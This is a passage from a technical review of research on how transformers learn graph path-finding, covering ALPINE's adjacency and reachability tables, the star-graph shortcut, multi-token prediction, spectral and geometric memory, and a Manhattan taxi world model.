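Take a graph with edges 1→3, 1→4, 2→3 and 3→5:

```
4 ← 1 → 3 → 5
        ↑
        2
```

Suppose the training data contain each edge as a path of its own, plus the path 2→3→5. The model is at node 1 and the target is 5, a combination that never occurs in training. To keep the numbers simple, let a weight be 5 where the training data show a link and 0 elsewhere:

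| Possible next node | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W^M, row for current node 1 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| W^V, row for target 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Sum | 0 | 0 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Probability | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 98.7% | 0.7% | 0.7% |

W^M gives the two legal steps equally high scores. W^V gives high scores to 3 and 5, the nodes that follow the origin on training paths to 5. Only node 3 scores highly in both. If the target changes to 4, the row for 4 in W^V gives a high score only to node 4, and the model steps there with 99.3 per cent probability.

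Both matrices are necessary, because W^M alone doesn't distinguish between 3 and 4, and W^V alone would score an illegal jump straight to 5 as highly as a step to 3.

Splitting the table in two also saves space. For 100 nodes, a separate score for every combination of current node, target and next node would take a million numbers, while the two matrices have 20,000. The split also lets the model handle a new pair of current node and target, since it can combine what it learned about node 1 from one training path with what it learned about target 5 from another.

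### What training stores

Training changes each weight according to the slope of the loss. For W^V, Wang and colleagues derive the slope as

Σ_i N(i, t) p(k | i, t) − Σ_i N(i, t, k).

Here N(i, t) is the number of times the training data contain current node i with target t, and N(i, t, k) is how many of those times k comes next. The slope is the number of times the model's probabilities predict k will come next on paths to t, minus the number of times it does. If k never comes next on such a path, the slope is always positive and training keeps lowering the weight. If k comes next at least once, the slope turns negative once the weight is low enough, so the weight stops falling. W^M behaves the same way for pairs of current and next nodes.

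The model therefore learns which edges occur in training and which nodes follow the origin on training paths to each target. Wang and colleagues call the second observed reachability, and it can include much less than true reachability. In the five-node graph, nodes 1, 2 and 3 can all reach node 5, but only node 3 appears between the origin and the target on training paths to node 5. The missing entries for nodes 1 and 2 cause no errors, because no edge leads into either node.

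Without the path 2→3→5 in the data, the row for target 5 would lose its entry for node 3 and favour only node 5. A search from either end would still find the route from 1 to 5, because the data would still contain the edges 1→3 and 3→5. But at node 1, the model's sums for nodes 3, 4 and 5 would all equal 5, so it would be equally likely to take the correct step to 3, enter the dead end at 4 or make the illegal jump to 5.

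Wang and colleagues argue that a model can't learn the missing entry because doing so would raise the training loss. This is true of the simplified model, though the effect may be small. Raising W^V[5, 3] would make the model slightly more likely to predict node 3 in the remaining training path to 5, where the next node is 5. This happens because all current nodes share the row for target 5. A model that could treat each combination of current node and target separately could predict the correct step from 1 without raising the loss, because the combination of current node 1 and target 5 never occurs in training.

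The follow-up paper *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) considers a model whose scores can be any function of the current node and the target. At the lowest possible training loss, the model's predictions match the frequencies in the data for every pair of current node and target that occurs there. Its predictions for all other pairs can be anything. Next-token prediction therefore allows a model to join path segments but doesn't specifically encourage it.

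### The tables in trained models

The simplified model's attention is fixed on the target by design. *ALPINE*'s ordinary one-layer, one-head models learned nearly the same pattern in training. While writing a path, they put almost all their attention on the target token, especially on graphs of 100 and 200 nodes, where accuracy was highest. The weights of these models also show what the head copies, which the attention pattern of hallway's target head did not.

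To recover the target's table, the researchers passed each node's embedding through the attention head's value weights and then to the output scores, both directly and through the MLP. They computed the current node's table the same way, but skipped the attention head. Computing the tables separately treats the MLP's response to two inputs together as the sum of its responses to each. This approximation is fairly good, with an average cosine similarity between 0.87 and 0.93 (1 means the directions match perfectly).

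On 100-node graphs, the large entries in the recovered adjacency table matched the real edges. The reachability table had high weights for pairs observed in training, but reachable pairs absent from the training data had almost the same weights as unreachable ones. On larger graphs the adjacency table was less exact, and above 200 nodes the researchers could no longer distinguish the reachability pattern.

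None of these experiments intervened on the target inside the network, but that gap matters less in a one-layer model than it did for hallway. The target can influence the prediction at the current node only through the attention output, so replacing that output with one from a run with another target is nearly the same experiment as changing the target in the prompt. High accuracy across many targets is therefore good evidence that the looked-up row affects the path. Replacing the attention output also couldn't damage the map, because the map is in the weights.

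Wang and colleagues tested graphs of 100 to 500 nodes and models ranging from one layer and one head to six of each, with 120 numbers in each node's vector. Accuracy tended to fall as the graph grew. Extra heads made little difference, and extra layers helped slightly at most. One would expect this from a lookup, because a table in the weights needs enough room for its entries but no extra layers for longer paths. The tree model's climb does need more layers for longer paths.

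Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Enhancing the Planning Capability of Language Models via Multi-Token Prediction*, later trained the one-layer, one-head model on 10 per cent of the connected pairs in 100-node graphs, plus all single edges. It wrote correct paths for 89.3 per cent of the remaining pairs. Feng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Abort in Transformer Planning*, trained a model with one layer, two heads and vectors of 384 numbers. It wrote valid paths more than 90 per cent of the time at every graph size from 100 to 500 nodes. In all five training runs, one head attended to the target and the other to the current position.

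Feng and colleagues also found that the model can check whether a step is legal almost independently of the target. They trained it to write a special abort token after an illegal step. Removing attention to the previous node lowered the average probability of that token from 0.99 to 0.008, while removing attention to the target lowered it only to 0.91. They separately trained models on a single 10×10 maze each, with the walls stored in the weights. Abort training reduced the share of paths that went through a wall from 22.5 to 9.4 per cent, partly by replacing those paths with aborts, but 20 to 23 per cent of paths still ended in the wrong place.

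*ALPINE* also tests a more familiar planning problem, Blocksworld, in which a player rearranges stacks of blocks one move at a time. Four blocks have 73 possible arrangements, which become the nodes of a graph. Models with vectors of only 30 numbers reached nearly 100 per cent accuracy, so the vectors do not always need as many numbers as the graph has nodes. The recovered table also reproduced a gap in the training data. The first 24 arrangements, apparently the single towers of four blocks, never occur partway through a training path, because the only move from a tower leads back to the arrangement before it. The model gave them low weights as steps towards other arrangements, although in the true graph every arrangement can be reached from every other.

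### Routes missing from the training paths

The clearest sign of the missing entries is how accuracy depends on the training data. Zhong and colleagues grouped test pairs by how far the model must go from the origin before it reaches a node that some training path to the same target passes through:

| Nearest node with an observed route to the target | Correct paths |
|---|---|
| The origin itself | 92.6% |
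| One step from the origin | 86.6% |
| Two steps | 63.8% |
| Further | 30.8% |

In the five-node graph, the pair 1 and 5 belongs to the second group if the training data includes the path 2→3→5, and to the third group otherwise. *ALPINE* found a similar drop even in models with six layers and six heads.

Missing entries may not explain the whole drop. A pair with many routes between its nodes is more likely to have one of them partly covered in training, so the lower groups probably contain more pairs with few routes. A random legal step is more often wrong for those pairs, whatever the model has learned. An accuracy of 63.8 per cent also doesn't show that the model joins segments, because it could choose a legal step at random and land on a node from which its table is complete.

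An outside program can exploit this element of chance. Feng and colleagues made the program restart from the original prompt whenever the model wrote its abort token or ended in the wrong place. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability π, the chance of success within K attempts is

1 − (1 − π)^K.

In the five-node example without the path 2→3→5, π is about one third, so at least one of five attempts would succeed 87 per cent of the time. In the experiments, restarts brought the share of valid paths to between 98.9 and 99.7 per cent. Restarting is a crude search, but the outside program runs it, and each attempt is still a series of lookups.

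Another remedy is to fill in the table during training. Zhong and colleagues trained models to predict the node after next as well as the next node. If a training path to target t reaches node m in two steps, the added prediction gives credit to every node with an edge to m, including nodes that no training path to t contains. In a simplified model, observed pairs had an average weight of 0.63, pairs the model could infer this way 0.34, and the rest about zero. The best versions raised accuracy in the two hardest groups to about 73 and 45 per cent. The inference happens during training, and the finished model still only looks up the result.

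The claim that ordinary training learns only observed reachability also now looks too strong. Feng and colleagues, several of whom also wrote *ALPINE*, recovered the reachability table for three model designs at five graph sizes. In 13 of the 15 cases, unobserved reachable pairs were closer in weight to observed reachable pairs than to unreachable pairs. The table clearly contains more than a list of training examples, though this might not reflect any inference about particular targets, since a well-connected node could simply have high weights for most of them.

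*Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others* (2025) reports that larger models were better at inferring indirect connections in grids but showed no comparable gain on graphs made of separate chains.

### From a table to distances

A reachability table needs only a yes or a no for each pair, but the weights can also encode how far away the target is. Khona, Okawa and colleagues (2024), in *Towards an Understanding of Stepwise Inference in Transformers*, trained a model with a single attention layer and no MLP on paths through one fixed graph. Its attention, too, concentrated on the target and the current node. They replaced the model with a simple rule: add the value vectors of those two nodes,

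v = v_target + v_current,

and move to the node whose embedding has the largest inner product with v. On 500 new pairs the rule was right 99.8 per cent of the time, against 99.6 per cent for the model. More than 75 per cent of the paths were identical in a larger comparison, which is better evidence that the rule describes the model than the matching accuracies are.

The target's contribution was larger for nodes closer to it in the graph. The model therefore favours steps that shorten the remaining distance, which would explain why its paths were shorter on average than the possible paths between the same nodes. Khona and colleagues also found that models learned to avoid illegal steps before they learned to end at the target. That order suggests the two parts of the sum can develop separately.

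This version of the lookup resembles a compass, except that closeness is measured along the graph's edges instead of in straight lines on a grid. It could also help with unfamiliar pairs, because a node's position relative to others may contain more information than the paths that included it. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) distinguishes this geometric memory from associative memory, which stores individual links. It is still unclear how much a given model relies on each.

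### Closeness to the target when the map is in the prompt

The same idea may apply to graphs a model has never seen. *Spectral Journey* (Cohen, Gromov and colleagues, 2025) trained two-layer transformers to write shortest paths in undirected graphs of three to ten nodes. Each prompt lists the edges, nodes, origin and target, with the edges shuffled and the nodes renumbered so that the model couldn't store one map in its weights. The two-layer model reached 99.42 per cent accuracy on new graphs, while one-layer models failed to learn the task. A two-layer model that worked like the tree model could climb only one edge, but shortest paths in these graphs can have up to nine edges.

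Cohen and colleagues propose that the model gives every edge a position and moves along the edge closest to the target. They describe these positions with the line graph, in which each edge of the original graph becomes a node, and two of these nodes connect if the original edges share an endpoint. If A is now the adjacency matrix of the line graph and D is a diagonal matrix with each node's number of neighbours, the normalised Laplacian is

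L̄ = I − D^(−1/2) A D^(−1/2).

Each eigenvector of this matrix assigns one number to every edge of the original graph. The eigenvectors with the smallest non-zero eigenvalues change most gradually across the line graph, so nearby edges tend to have similar numbers. The spectral embedding uses an edge's numbers from a few of these eigenvectors as its coordinates.

For the chain A–B–C–D–E, the first coordinate is 0.58 for edge AB, 0.41 for BC, −0.41 for CD and −0.58 for DE. Suppose the path is at C and the target is E. The only edge at E is DE. CD is 0.17 from DE and BC is 0.99 from it, so the next step is along CD to D. If the target is A instead, BC is the closer edge and the next step is to B.

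Spectral Line Navigation, the algorithm that Cohen and colleagues derived from this idea, repeats that comparison at every step. It measures the distance from each edge at the current node to each edge at the target and follows the edge with the smallest distance. The algorithm uses the target as a reference point and does not plan a route in advance.

The algorithm found shortest paths in 99.32 per cent of tests. One coordinate was enough for roughly 80 per cent of graphs, and the others needed more. The researchers seem to have added coordinates until the algorithm succeeded. If so, the figure is not the accuracy of one fixed rule. In the 3×3 maze, the number of coordinates changes which step the algorithm takes from (0,0) when the target is at (2,0). With one coordinate, the two possible steps tie. With two, three or four, the algorithm chooses the dead end at (1,0), and it chooses (0,1)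 only with five.

Some evidence suggests that the trained model works this way. After the first layer, the marker at the end of each edge represents that edge, much as the semicolons do in Stan and Terry. Distances between these representations had a correlation of 0.92 with distances in the spectral embedding, but the researchers first averaged the model's distances over 100 shuffled and renumbered versions of each graph. In any one prompt, a marker can receive information only from the edges before it, so the distances available to the model when it chooses a step may be much less accurate.

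In the second layer, some heads attend to edges at the current node and others to edges at the target. In the four-head model, the target head's average attention, out of a maximum of 1, was 0.87 for edges at the target and 0.04 for other edges. These heads supply information needed to compare the two sets of edges, but this doesn't show that the model compares them. The heads run in parallel, so neither kind can use the other's output in that layer, and each head outputs a mixture of edges. The final MLP would have to compute from these mixtures which of the current node's edges is closest to the target, and Cohen and colleagues don't show how it does so.

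The model's errors fit the proposal reasonably well. They occurred mostly where other paths were only slightly longer than the shortest one, as expected if the model estimates distances imperfectly. The researchers also predicted that a model would need at least as many numbers per vector as the graph has edges, which is up to 45 in a ten-node graph. Models with 64 numbers per vector learned the task and those with 32 failed, though 32 were enough when graphs had at most 25 edges. Both results would also fit many other methods that lose accuracy on crowded graphs.

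Cohen and colleagues don't report changing the target or the distances inside a trained model, so they haven't shown that closeness to the target causes the model's choices. One test would be to replace the target head's output with its output for another target, which should redirect the path. To test distance itself, a researcher could move the representation of one edge at a fork closer to those of the target's edges, without changing which nodes that edge connects. If the model chooses by closeness, it should then take that edge even when it leads the wrong way.

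## What kind of training makes a model plan from the target

The maze models and the tree model learned to use the target through ordinary next-token prediction. On star graphs, where the only fork is at the centre, the same training can produce a model that does not use the target.

In a star, the origin is the centre and the target is the end of one arm. The seven-node tree used earlier to illustrate the backward climb is a star with two arms, 0→3→2→1 and 0→4→6→5. The target matters only for the first step, which should go to 3 if the target is 1 and to 4 if the target is 5.

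Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, trained several networks on 200,000 such graphs, with the edges shuffled and the nodes renumbered each time. In most cases the networks fitted their training examples almost perfectly, but on new stars of the same size they found the right arm about as often as random guessing would.

### Why the first step gets so little training signal

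During next-token training, the model receives the correct path so far and predicts the next node. For the path 0, 3, 2, 1, it can predict 2 by finding the edge that leaves 3, and 1 by finding the edge that leaves 2, without using the target. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this shortcut the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its trainer's cues. Once the model has learned the shortcut, it learns nothing more from predicting the later nodes, and only the first step can still train it to trace an arm back from the target.

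The first step is hard to learn from because the model gets no credit for a partly correct method. If each arm has four nodes, the model has to step back from the target three times to reach the arm's first node. Suppose that at each step it could learn any of ten lookups, such as "find this node in the list and copy the token two places before it". There are then 10³, or 1,000, combinations, and one wrong lookup usually gives a wrong answer, just as three do. In general, l steps with C candidate lookups each give C^l combinations. Bachmann and Nagarajan concede that this estimate is too pessimistic for a model inclined to repeat the same lookup, which would have only C possibilities to try.

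They tested the explanation by changing what the model had to predict. These are the results for GPT-2 Large, a pretrained language model:

| Star graph | Ordinary training | First step only | Earlier path hidden | Path reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 arms of 4 nodes | 48.9% | 50.2% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 2 arms of 19 nodes | 49.2% | 50.4% | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| 5 arms of 4 nodes | 19.4% | 18.9% | 99.0% | 99.6% |
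| 10 arms of 4 nodes | 10.3% | 10.4% | 97.8% | 99.8% |
| 20 arms of 4 nodes | 3.5% | 4.5% | 0.0% | 99.9% |

The second column of results shows that the first step is hard to learn even when there are no later nodes to copy. The shortcut therefore hurts training because it lets the model predict the rest of the path by copying, so those nodes no longer help it learn the first step.

In the third column, the researchers replaced the earlier nodes of the path with dummy tokens, so the model had to work out every node from the prompt. On a five-armed star, it learned the nodes nearest the target first, as expected if each step back built on the one before. But this training often failed completely, and *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) also notes that it did not work consistently. Reversing the path makes the task easy because every node then has only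 one possible successor.

Bachmann and Nagarajan also checked that the ordinary models used the shortcut. They supplied a randomly chosen first step and let the model continue. GPT-2 Large followed that arm to its end at least 99.7 per cent of the time, except on stars with 20 arms. The model had learned the connections and could write a legal path, but the target didn't affect where the path went or where it stopped.

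### Easier versions of the same step

The smallest stars in that study had four nodes per arm, just beyond what a small model can learn in this way. In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) trained an eight-layer transformer with 1.6 million parameters to predict only the first step, using one arm length at a time. With three nodes per arm, it learned the task for most numbers of arms. With four, it learned to name a neighbour of the centre but not to pick the right one, and extra layers or attention heads didn't help.

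Much larger pretrained models did only slightly better. After fine-tuning, GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B could find the first step on arms of five nodes but not six. GPT-5.4, which the researchers could not fine-tune, succeeded with seven nodes when the prompt included solved examples. All these models had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

Models trained on arms of five nodes did better than chance on arms of up to eight, although models trained directly on those longer arms did no better than guessing. The mistakes suggest that the models had learned to trace the arm back from the target. When Qwen2.5-7B failed on arms longer than those in its training, 95 per cent of its wrong answers were nodes further along the correct arm. It would make this error if it started at the target and stopped too early. If it had been guessing between arms, its wrong answers would have been neighbours of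 the centre on other arms.

The small transformer concentrated its attention on the target's arm when training had succeeded with three or more arms, and spread it evenly over all the arms when training had failed. This also fits a backward climb, though Xu and colleagues did not test that explanation by changing the target inside the network.

If a longer climb only repeats the steps of a shorter one, training that includes short climbs should help with long ones. Arvid Frydenlund tested several versions of this idea in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*. The baseline, a small causal transformer, failed on a star with two arms of four nodes even after training on 100 million newly generated examples. Any of several changes to the training made it able to learn small stars, including mixing arm lengths and randomly masking earlier nodes in the path.

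One of these changes was to name a random node on the correct arm as the target during training, instead of always naming the last one. In the seven-node star, for example, the model might have to write 0, 3, 2, 1 whether the prompt names 3, 2 or 1. If the prompt names 3, the model can copy the target as its first step. If it names 2, the model has to step back once from the target, and if it names 1, twice. The later nodes are as easy to copy as before, so the shortcut remains available, yet the model learns to use the target. Frydenlund therefore argues that training doesn't need to block the shortcut as long as it breaks the hard step into easier ones.

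The amount of data also matters. With a fixed set of examples and other settings from the original experiment, the random targets worked in only three of 20 runs. None of the changes worked reliably as the arms became longer or more numerous.

The difficulty may also have little to do with choosing between arms. In another experiment, the model first had to list the nodes next to the centre, each paired with the end of its arm. Each arm has only one end, so this required no choice. The model learned which nodes were next to the centre and which were ends, but usually couldn't match them, so it had not learned how to trace an arm through a shuffled list.

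The order of the edges in the prompt is part of this problem. A causal transformer can't look ahead, so it needs different methods depending on whether 3→2 comes before or after 2→1. When Frydenlund kept each arm's edges in order and only interleaved the arms, ordinary training worked on small stars.

### Predicting more than one token ahead

Another way to supply easier steps is to make the model predict several future tokens at once. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, gave a transformer k output layers on top of the same network. From the tokens up to position t, output m has to predict the token at position t + m. The training loss is

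−(1/T) Σ_t (1/k) Σ_m log p_m(x_{t+m} | x_1, …, x_t),

where T is the number of positions. With k = 1, this is ordinary next-token prediction. At test time they used only the first output and generated one token at a time, so the extra outputs could help only by changing what the shared network had learned.

On star graphs with two arms of four nodes, a model with two outputs instead of one solved every test graph after training on 500,000 examples, while the ordinary model stayed at 50 per cent.

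The researchers then trained models on trees that branch at every intermediate node, so a model can no longer copy the only next node. Ordinary models now improved with more data and more parameters, but models trained to predict several tokens still did better in most settings. The benefit of predicting several tokens therefore can't come only from blocking the shortcut.

They also tried two tasks without graphs. In Countdown, the model has to combine given numbers to reach a target number. In 3-SAT, it has to assign true or false to variables so that every clause in a logical formula holds. With seven outputs, accuracy rose from 60.3 to 64.9 per cent on Countdown and from 10.4 to 87.5 per cent on 3-SAT. More outputs did not always help, since three did better than four on both tasks.

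#### The reverse-reasoning circuit

To find out what the extra prediction teaches, Huang and colleagues analysed a simplified two-layer transformer on stars with two arms of two nodes. Suppose the prompt lists the edges 0→4, 3→2, 4→6 and 0→3, followed by target 2 and origin 0. The circuit finds the first step in two stages:

1. In the first layer, each position that matters copies the token just before it. The final position, which holds the origin, receives the target, 2. In the edge 3→2, the position of 2 receives 3.
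2. In the second layer, the final position looks for 2 in the edge list, ignoring the copy in the question. It finds the 2 in 3→2 and retrieves the 3 stored there.

The model then outputs 3. If the target is 6, the same lookup finds the edge 4→6 and returns 4. This lookup is a one-edge version of the tree model's climb, with the second layer acting as a deduction head.

The extra output helps because, in the simplified model, it reads the first layer's result directly. At the origin, it should predict the token after next, which is the target. The target always comes just before the origin in the prompt, so training pushes the first layer to copy the preceding token. Attention in this layer depends only on the distance between positions, so the layer does the same throughout the edge list, copying each edge's first node to the position of its second. The second layer then only has to learn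 to match nodes.

With next-token prediction, the first layer receives its training signal only through the second layer, which initially averages over all positions. The correct answer, 3, is somewhere in the edge list but never just before the origin, because the target is in that position. The first updates therefore weaken attention to the preceding token and strengthen attention to earlier ones, which is the opposite of what the circuit needs.

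#### What the proof covers

Huang and colleagues prove both results, but under restrictive conditions. They train the first layer on the extra prediction alone, then freeze it and train the second layer on the next token, whereas in practice both layers train together. Their result about next-token prediction covers only the direction of the first updates, so the model might still recover later in training.

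The stars in the proof are also unusually easy, because the correct first step is next to the target. Bachmann and Nagarajan expected ordinary training to succeed on them, and Xu and colleagues did not test them because a model can solve them without looking ahead. The failure in the proof may therefore come from the simplified network and differ from the failure on longer arms.

On longer arms, the token after next is not the target at the first step. For a path 0, a, b, c, t, the second output has to predict t from b, c from a, and b from the origin. Predicting t only requires copying the target, while c can be found by stepping back once from the target and b by stepping back twice. The first output has to step back three times to find a. The second output therefore provides the graded series of easier problems that Frydenlund considers necessary, which seems to explain the results on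 longer stars better than the two-layer proof does.

The researchers found similar attention patterns in an ordinary transformer with eight layers and eight heads, trained on stars with five arms of four nodes. This suggests the backward lookup isn't limited to the simplified model, but attention patterns alone don't show that changing the larger network's internal representation of the target would change the path it outputs.

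### Proofs about models that write out a search

A model can avoid the hidden climb by writing the path from the target back to the root before it writes the answer. For target 1 in the seven-node tree, it would write 1, 2, 3, 0 and then 0, 3, 2, 1. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* proves that a one-layer transformer can learn to do this, including on trees it has not seen before.

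For the backward half, one attention head is enough. If x is the vector for the current node and y_j is the vector for the child in edge j, the head gives that edge a weight proportional to

exp(y_jᵀ B x),

where B is the matrix that training adjusts. In the solution, y_jᵀ B x equals a large number α if the two nodes are the same and zero otherwise. The head therefore attends to the edge that leads into the current node and retrieves its parent. On the first step in the seven-node tree, α = 5 would put 95.5 per cent of the attention on the correct edge, and α = 10 would put more than 99.9 per cent there.

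The full task needs two heads. One finds the next node, while the other tracks the stage and triggers the switch to the forward path when the model reaches the root. The model uses the target only as the starting point for the first lookup. Each later lookup on the way back starts from the node the model has just written, so changing the target at that stage should not change the path.

The proof simplifies the task in several ways. Each edge enters the network as a single vector containing both parent and child, so the model doesn't have to learn to join them. For the backward task, the node vectors are linearly independent and training changes only B. The training examples also contain every step of the backward path, so the model doesn't have to learn several lookups from the final answer alone.

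Experiments with more ordinary transformers support the main conclusion. Maltoni and Ferrara's two-layer tree model did far better when it wrote paths from leaf to root, and models solved nearly all of Bachmann and Nagarajan's star graphs when they wrote the path in reverse. Xu and colleagues found that language models trained to write out the backward search could solve star graphs with 20 nodes per arm after only 20 training updates.

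Ma and Sojoudi (November 2026) study written-out depth-first search instead. At each node, their hand-built network moves to an unvisited child that leads to the target within the network's lookahead distance. If there is no such child, it continues an ordinary depth-first search.

In the seven-node star, target 5 is three edges from the centre. A four-layer network can look three edges ahead, so it goes straight to 4. A three-layer network can look only two edges ahead, so it doesn't find the target through either child. It then moves to the lowest-numbered child, 3, and has to explore that whole arm before backing up.

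Their proof about training covers a two-layer network that doesn't look ahead for the target. They fix the first layer, which copies each token's predecessor, and train the second layer's attention from a carefully chosen starting point. Every training graph is a renumbered copy of a single graph in which no edge leads to the target, so the correct search always visits every reachable node and returns to the root, whichever target the prompt names. This training can't teach a model to prefer a child that leads to the target.

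The experiments support the proven result. In graphs of 16 nodes, the attention weights grew at nearly the predicted rates. The researchers tested the network on 64,325 search states from 300 random graphs, and it eventually chose a valid move in all of them. But the target doesn't affect which moves are valid in such a search, so this success is evidence that a transformer can learn to search, not that it learns to search towards a target.

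### Star graphs stored in the weights

A model can also learn the first step if it memorises one star instead of reading a new one each time. Nagarajan returned to the task with Shahriar Noroozizadeh and others in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (October 2025). They trained a transformer on the individual edges of one huge star, in both directions. For 75 per cent of the arms, they also gave it the end of the arm as a target and trained it to predict only the first step towards it. They tested it on the remaining arms, whose edges it had learned separately but whose full paths it had never seen.

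Accuracy on these new targets was as high as 100 per cent on stars of up to 50,000 nodes. Each arm had at most ten nodes, so a 50,000-node star had at least 5,000 arms, and guessing would almost never work. The arms were all the same length and did not overlap, so the model had no shorter paths to learn from and no familiar segments to reuse.

This is hard to explain if the weights store only a list of edges. In such an associative memory, each node has an arbitrary vector Φ, and the score for a link from u to v is

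Φ(u)ᵀ W Φ(v),

where the matrix W records which nodes are neighbours. To find the first step, the model would have to look up the target's neighbour, then that node's neighbour, and so on along the arm. Training on the first step alone should make this as hard to learn as it was with the graph in the prompt.

The researchers propose that the model uses a geometric memory, in which the score is simply Φ(u)·Φ(v) and the vectors themselves reflect the shape of the graph. If all the nodes on an arm have similar vectors, the model can compare the target with each neighbour of the centre and choose the closest match. Suppose nodes 1, 2 and 3 in the small star all have the vector (1, 0), and nodes 4, 5 and 6 have (0, 1). For target 1, node 3 scores 1 and node 4 scores 0. The model needs only one comparison, however long the arm is.

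In the trained transformer, the vectors for the first and last nodes of an arm were more alike than those from different arms. The same pattern appeared when the researchers trained a model only on edges, without any paths, so the geometry doesn't depend on practice at finding paths. When they then trained that model on the first step alone, it did well on new targets. Models failed to learn the task when the researchers froze the node vectors so that this geometry couldn't develop. This is stronger evidence that the geometry matters than the similarity itself. A more direct test would be to give a target the vector of a node on another arm and see whether the model's first step switches to that arm.

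The researchers do not yet know why the geometry develops. On small graphs, the associative memory appeared after about two training steps and the geometric one only after about 100, so the geometry doesn't develop simply because it is easier to learn. The same architectures could also store small graphs associatively when their node vectors were frozen, so they have the capacity for a solution other than the geometric one. In a simpler model with only node vectors, the researchers found that training gradually favours patterns that vary slowly across the graph, much like the spectral coordinates in the previous section. They have not shown that this explains the geometry in transformers, where both kinds of memory can develop together.

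The result also seems to conflict with *ALPINE*, whose models often failed when the training paths did not show that a node could reach the target. The researchers suspect that their separate training on edges explains the difference. The reverse edges may be just as important, since the model could not learn the largest stars without them. The model starts from the far end of an arm, and training only on edges that point outwards does little to teach it to associate that end with the nodes before it.

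Whether a model uses the target to choose its path depends on the training signal as well as the architecture. GPT-2 Large did not use the target after ordinary training on small star graphs, but it did after training that hid the earlier path, with no change to its layers. Mazes and random trees may provide a better signal without special training because their forks lie at many distances from the target. A model can first learn the choices next to the target, then extend the same method to those further away. This would explain why the tree model learned to climb backward from the target, as far as its six layers allowed, when it was trained only on next-token prediction.

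## A direction to the destination in a model of Manhattan taxi rides

A driver who knows which way the target lies can often cross a city without planning a route. A transformer trained on taxi rides through Manhattan learned to use such a direction, which wouldn't work on graphs with arbitrary node numbers. Researchers have located the direction inside the model, turned it to send the taxi elsewhere, and removed it to see which abilities the model loses. Nobody had done all three with the target information in the maze, tree and graph models described so far.

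### A map that looked incoherent

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, represented Manhattan as a graph of 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each ride in their training data gives the origin and the target, then a series of moves in any of eight compass directions, then an end token. The prompt contains no connection list, so a model has to store the streets in its weights, as *ALPINE*'s models did. It also has to work out where the taxi is, because the ride doesn't name the intersections along the way.

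The models were trained on three kinds of rides. Some were shortest routes between real pickup and drop-off points, and others were shortest routes after random changes to the street lengths. The third kind were random walks of up to 100 moves from a random intersection, and the target was wherever the walk ended. The random-walk model has 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters, about 80 times as many as Stan.

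This model nearly always predicted a legal move, and a linear probe could read the current intersection with 99 per cent accuracy. The model did much worse on stricter tests. Two routes that reach the same intersection with the same target should allow the same continuations, but the model treated them differently about half the time. In a detour test, the researchers replaced three quarters of its moves with the legal move it ranked lowest, and the share of valid rides fell from 99 to 51 per cent. When they tried to draw a street map that fitted the model's routes, they had to include streets that ran in impossible directions and passed over other streets.

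Vafa and colleagues concluded that their models were "very far from recovering the true street map of New York City". They also checked whether a model with a good map could have produced this result by making occasional errors. Adding random errors to correct routes, at the model's error rate, produced a much better map. But this check treats errors as isolated, and a model with a good map could make many related errors if it lost track of the taxi's position.

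### Reading and moving the taxi's position

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, looked inside the random-walk model and found a good map. They used difference-of-means directions, which require no trained probe. To get the direction for an intersection v, they averaged the residual stream over many visits to v and subtracted the overall average:

u(v) = c(v) − c̄.

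One can read the taxi's position from the model by finding the intersection whose average activity is closest to the current activity. At layer 18, this method was at least 90 per cent accurate on new rides for 99.6 per cent of intersections.

They then moved the taxi inside the model. Suppose the taxi is at X, one move from the target, and T is another intersection one move from the same target, but in a different direction. At layer 11, they changed the residual stream h to

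h + 1.5 u(T) − 1.5 u(X).

If the model uses this information, its next move should be the one that leads from T to the target. It chose that move in 93 per cent of 200 cases, compared with none without the edit and 8 per cent with the directions of random intersections. This edit changes the position on the map, unlike the edits to maze connections, which changed the map itself.

The model also stores how the streets connect. Beckmann and colleagues trained a separate linear probe for each of the eight moves to predict which intersection the move would lead to. The probes were right 89.2 per cent of the time at intersections left out of their training.

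A difference of means isn't always the best direction for reading a variable. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared directions of the form

w ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ

in three language models. Here Δμ is the difference between the means of two groups, and Σ describes how much examples vary within each group. A small λ gives less weight to dimensions where examples of the same group vary a lot, which usually helps a probe separate the groups. A large λ gives the plain difference of means. In 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept, the best steering directions were at least as close to the difference of means as the best reading directions were.

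The taxi model fits this pattern. Directions from trained probes moved the taxi successfully in at most 59 per cent of cases, while differences of means did so in 93 per cent.

### Why random walks teach a direction

A model can learn to head for a target from random walks because each prompt names the place where the walk ended. Among all the random walks that end at a particular place, moves towards it are more common than moves away from it, so a model that represents the direction to that place can make better predictions.

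*Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) works this out exactly for an open square grid. Suppose the walk has τ steps left and must end x blocks east and y blocks north of its current position. With μ = (x + y)/τ and ν = (x − y)/τ, the probabilities of the next step are

P(east) = ¼(1 + μ)(1 + ν)
P(west) = ¼(1 − μ)(1 − ν)
P(north) = ¼(1 + μ)(1 − ν)
P(south) = ¼(1 − μ)(1 + ν).

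If the target is four blocks east and 20 steps remain, the next step is east with 36 per cent probability and west with 16 per cent. With six steps left, the probabilities are 69 and 3 per cent. The best prediction therefore depends on the target's direction and on its distance relative to the number of steps left.

The formula doesn't apply exactly to the taxi rides, which vary in length and follow real streets. But by the same reasoning, training should reward a weak pull towards the target that gets stronger as the ride approaches its maximum length.

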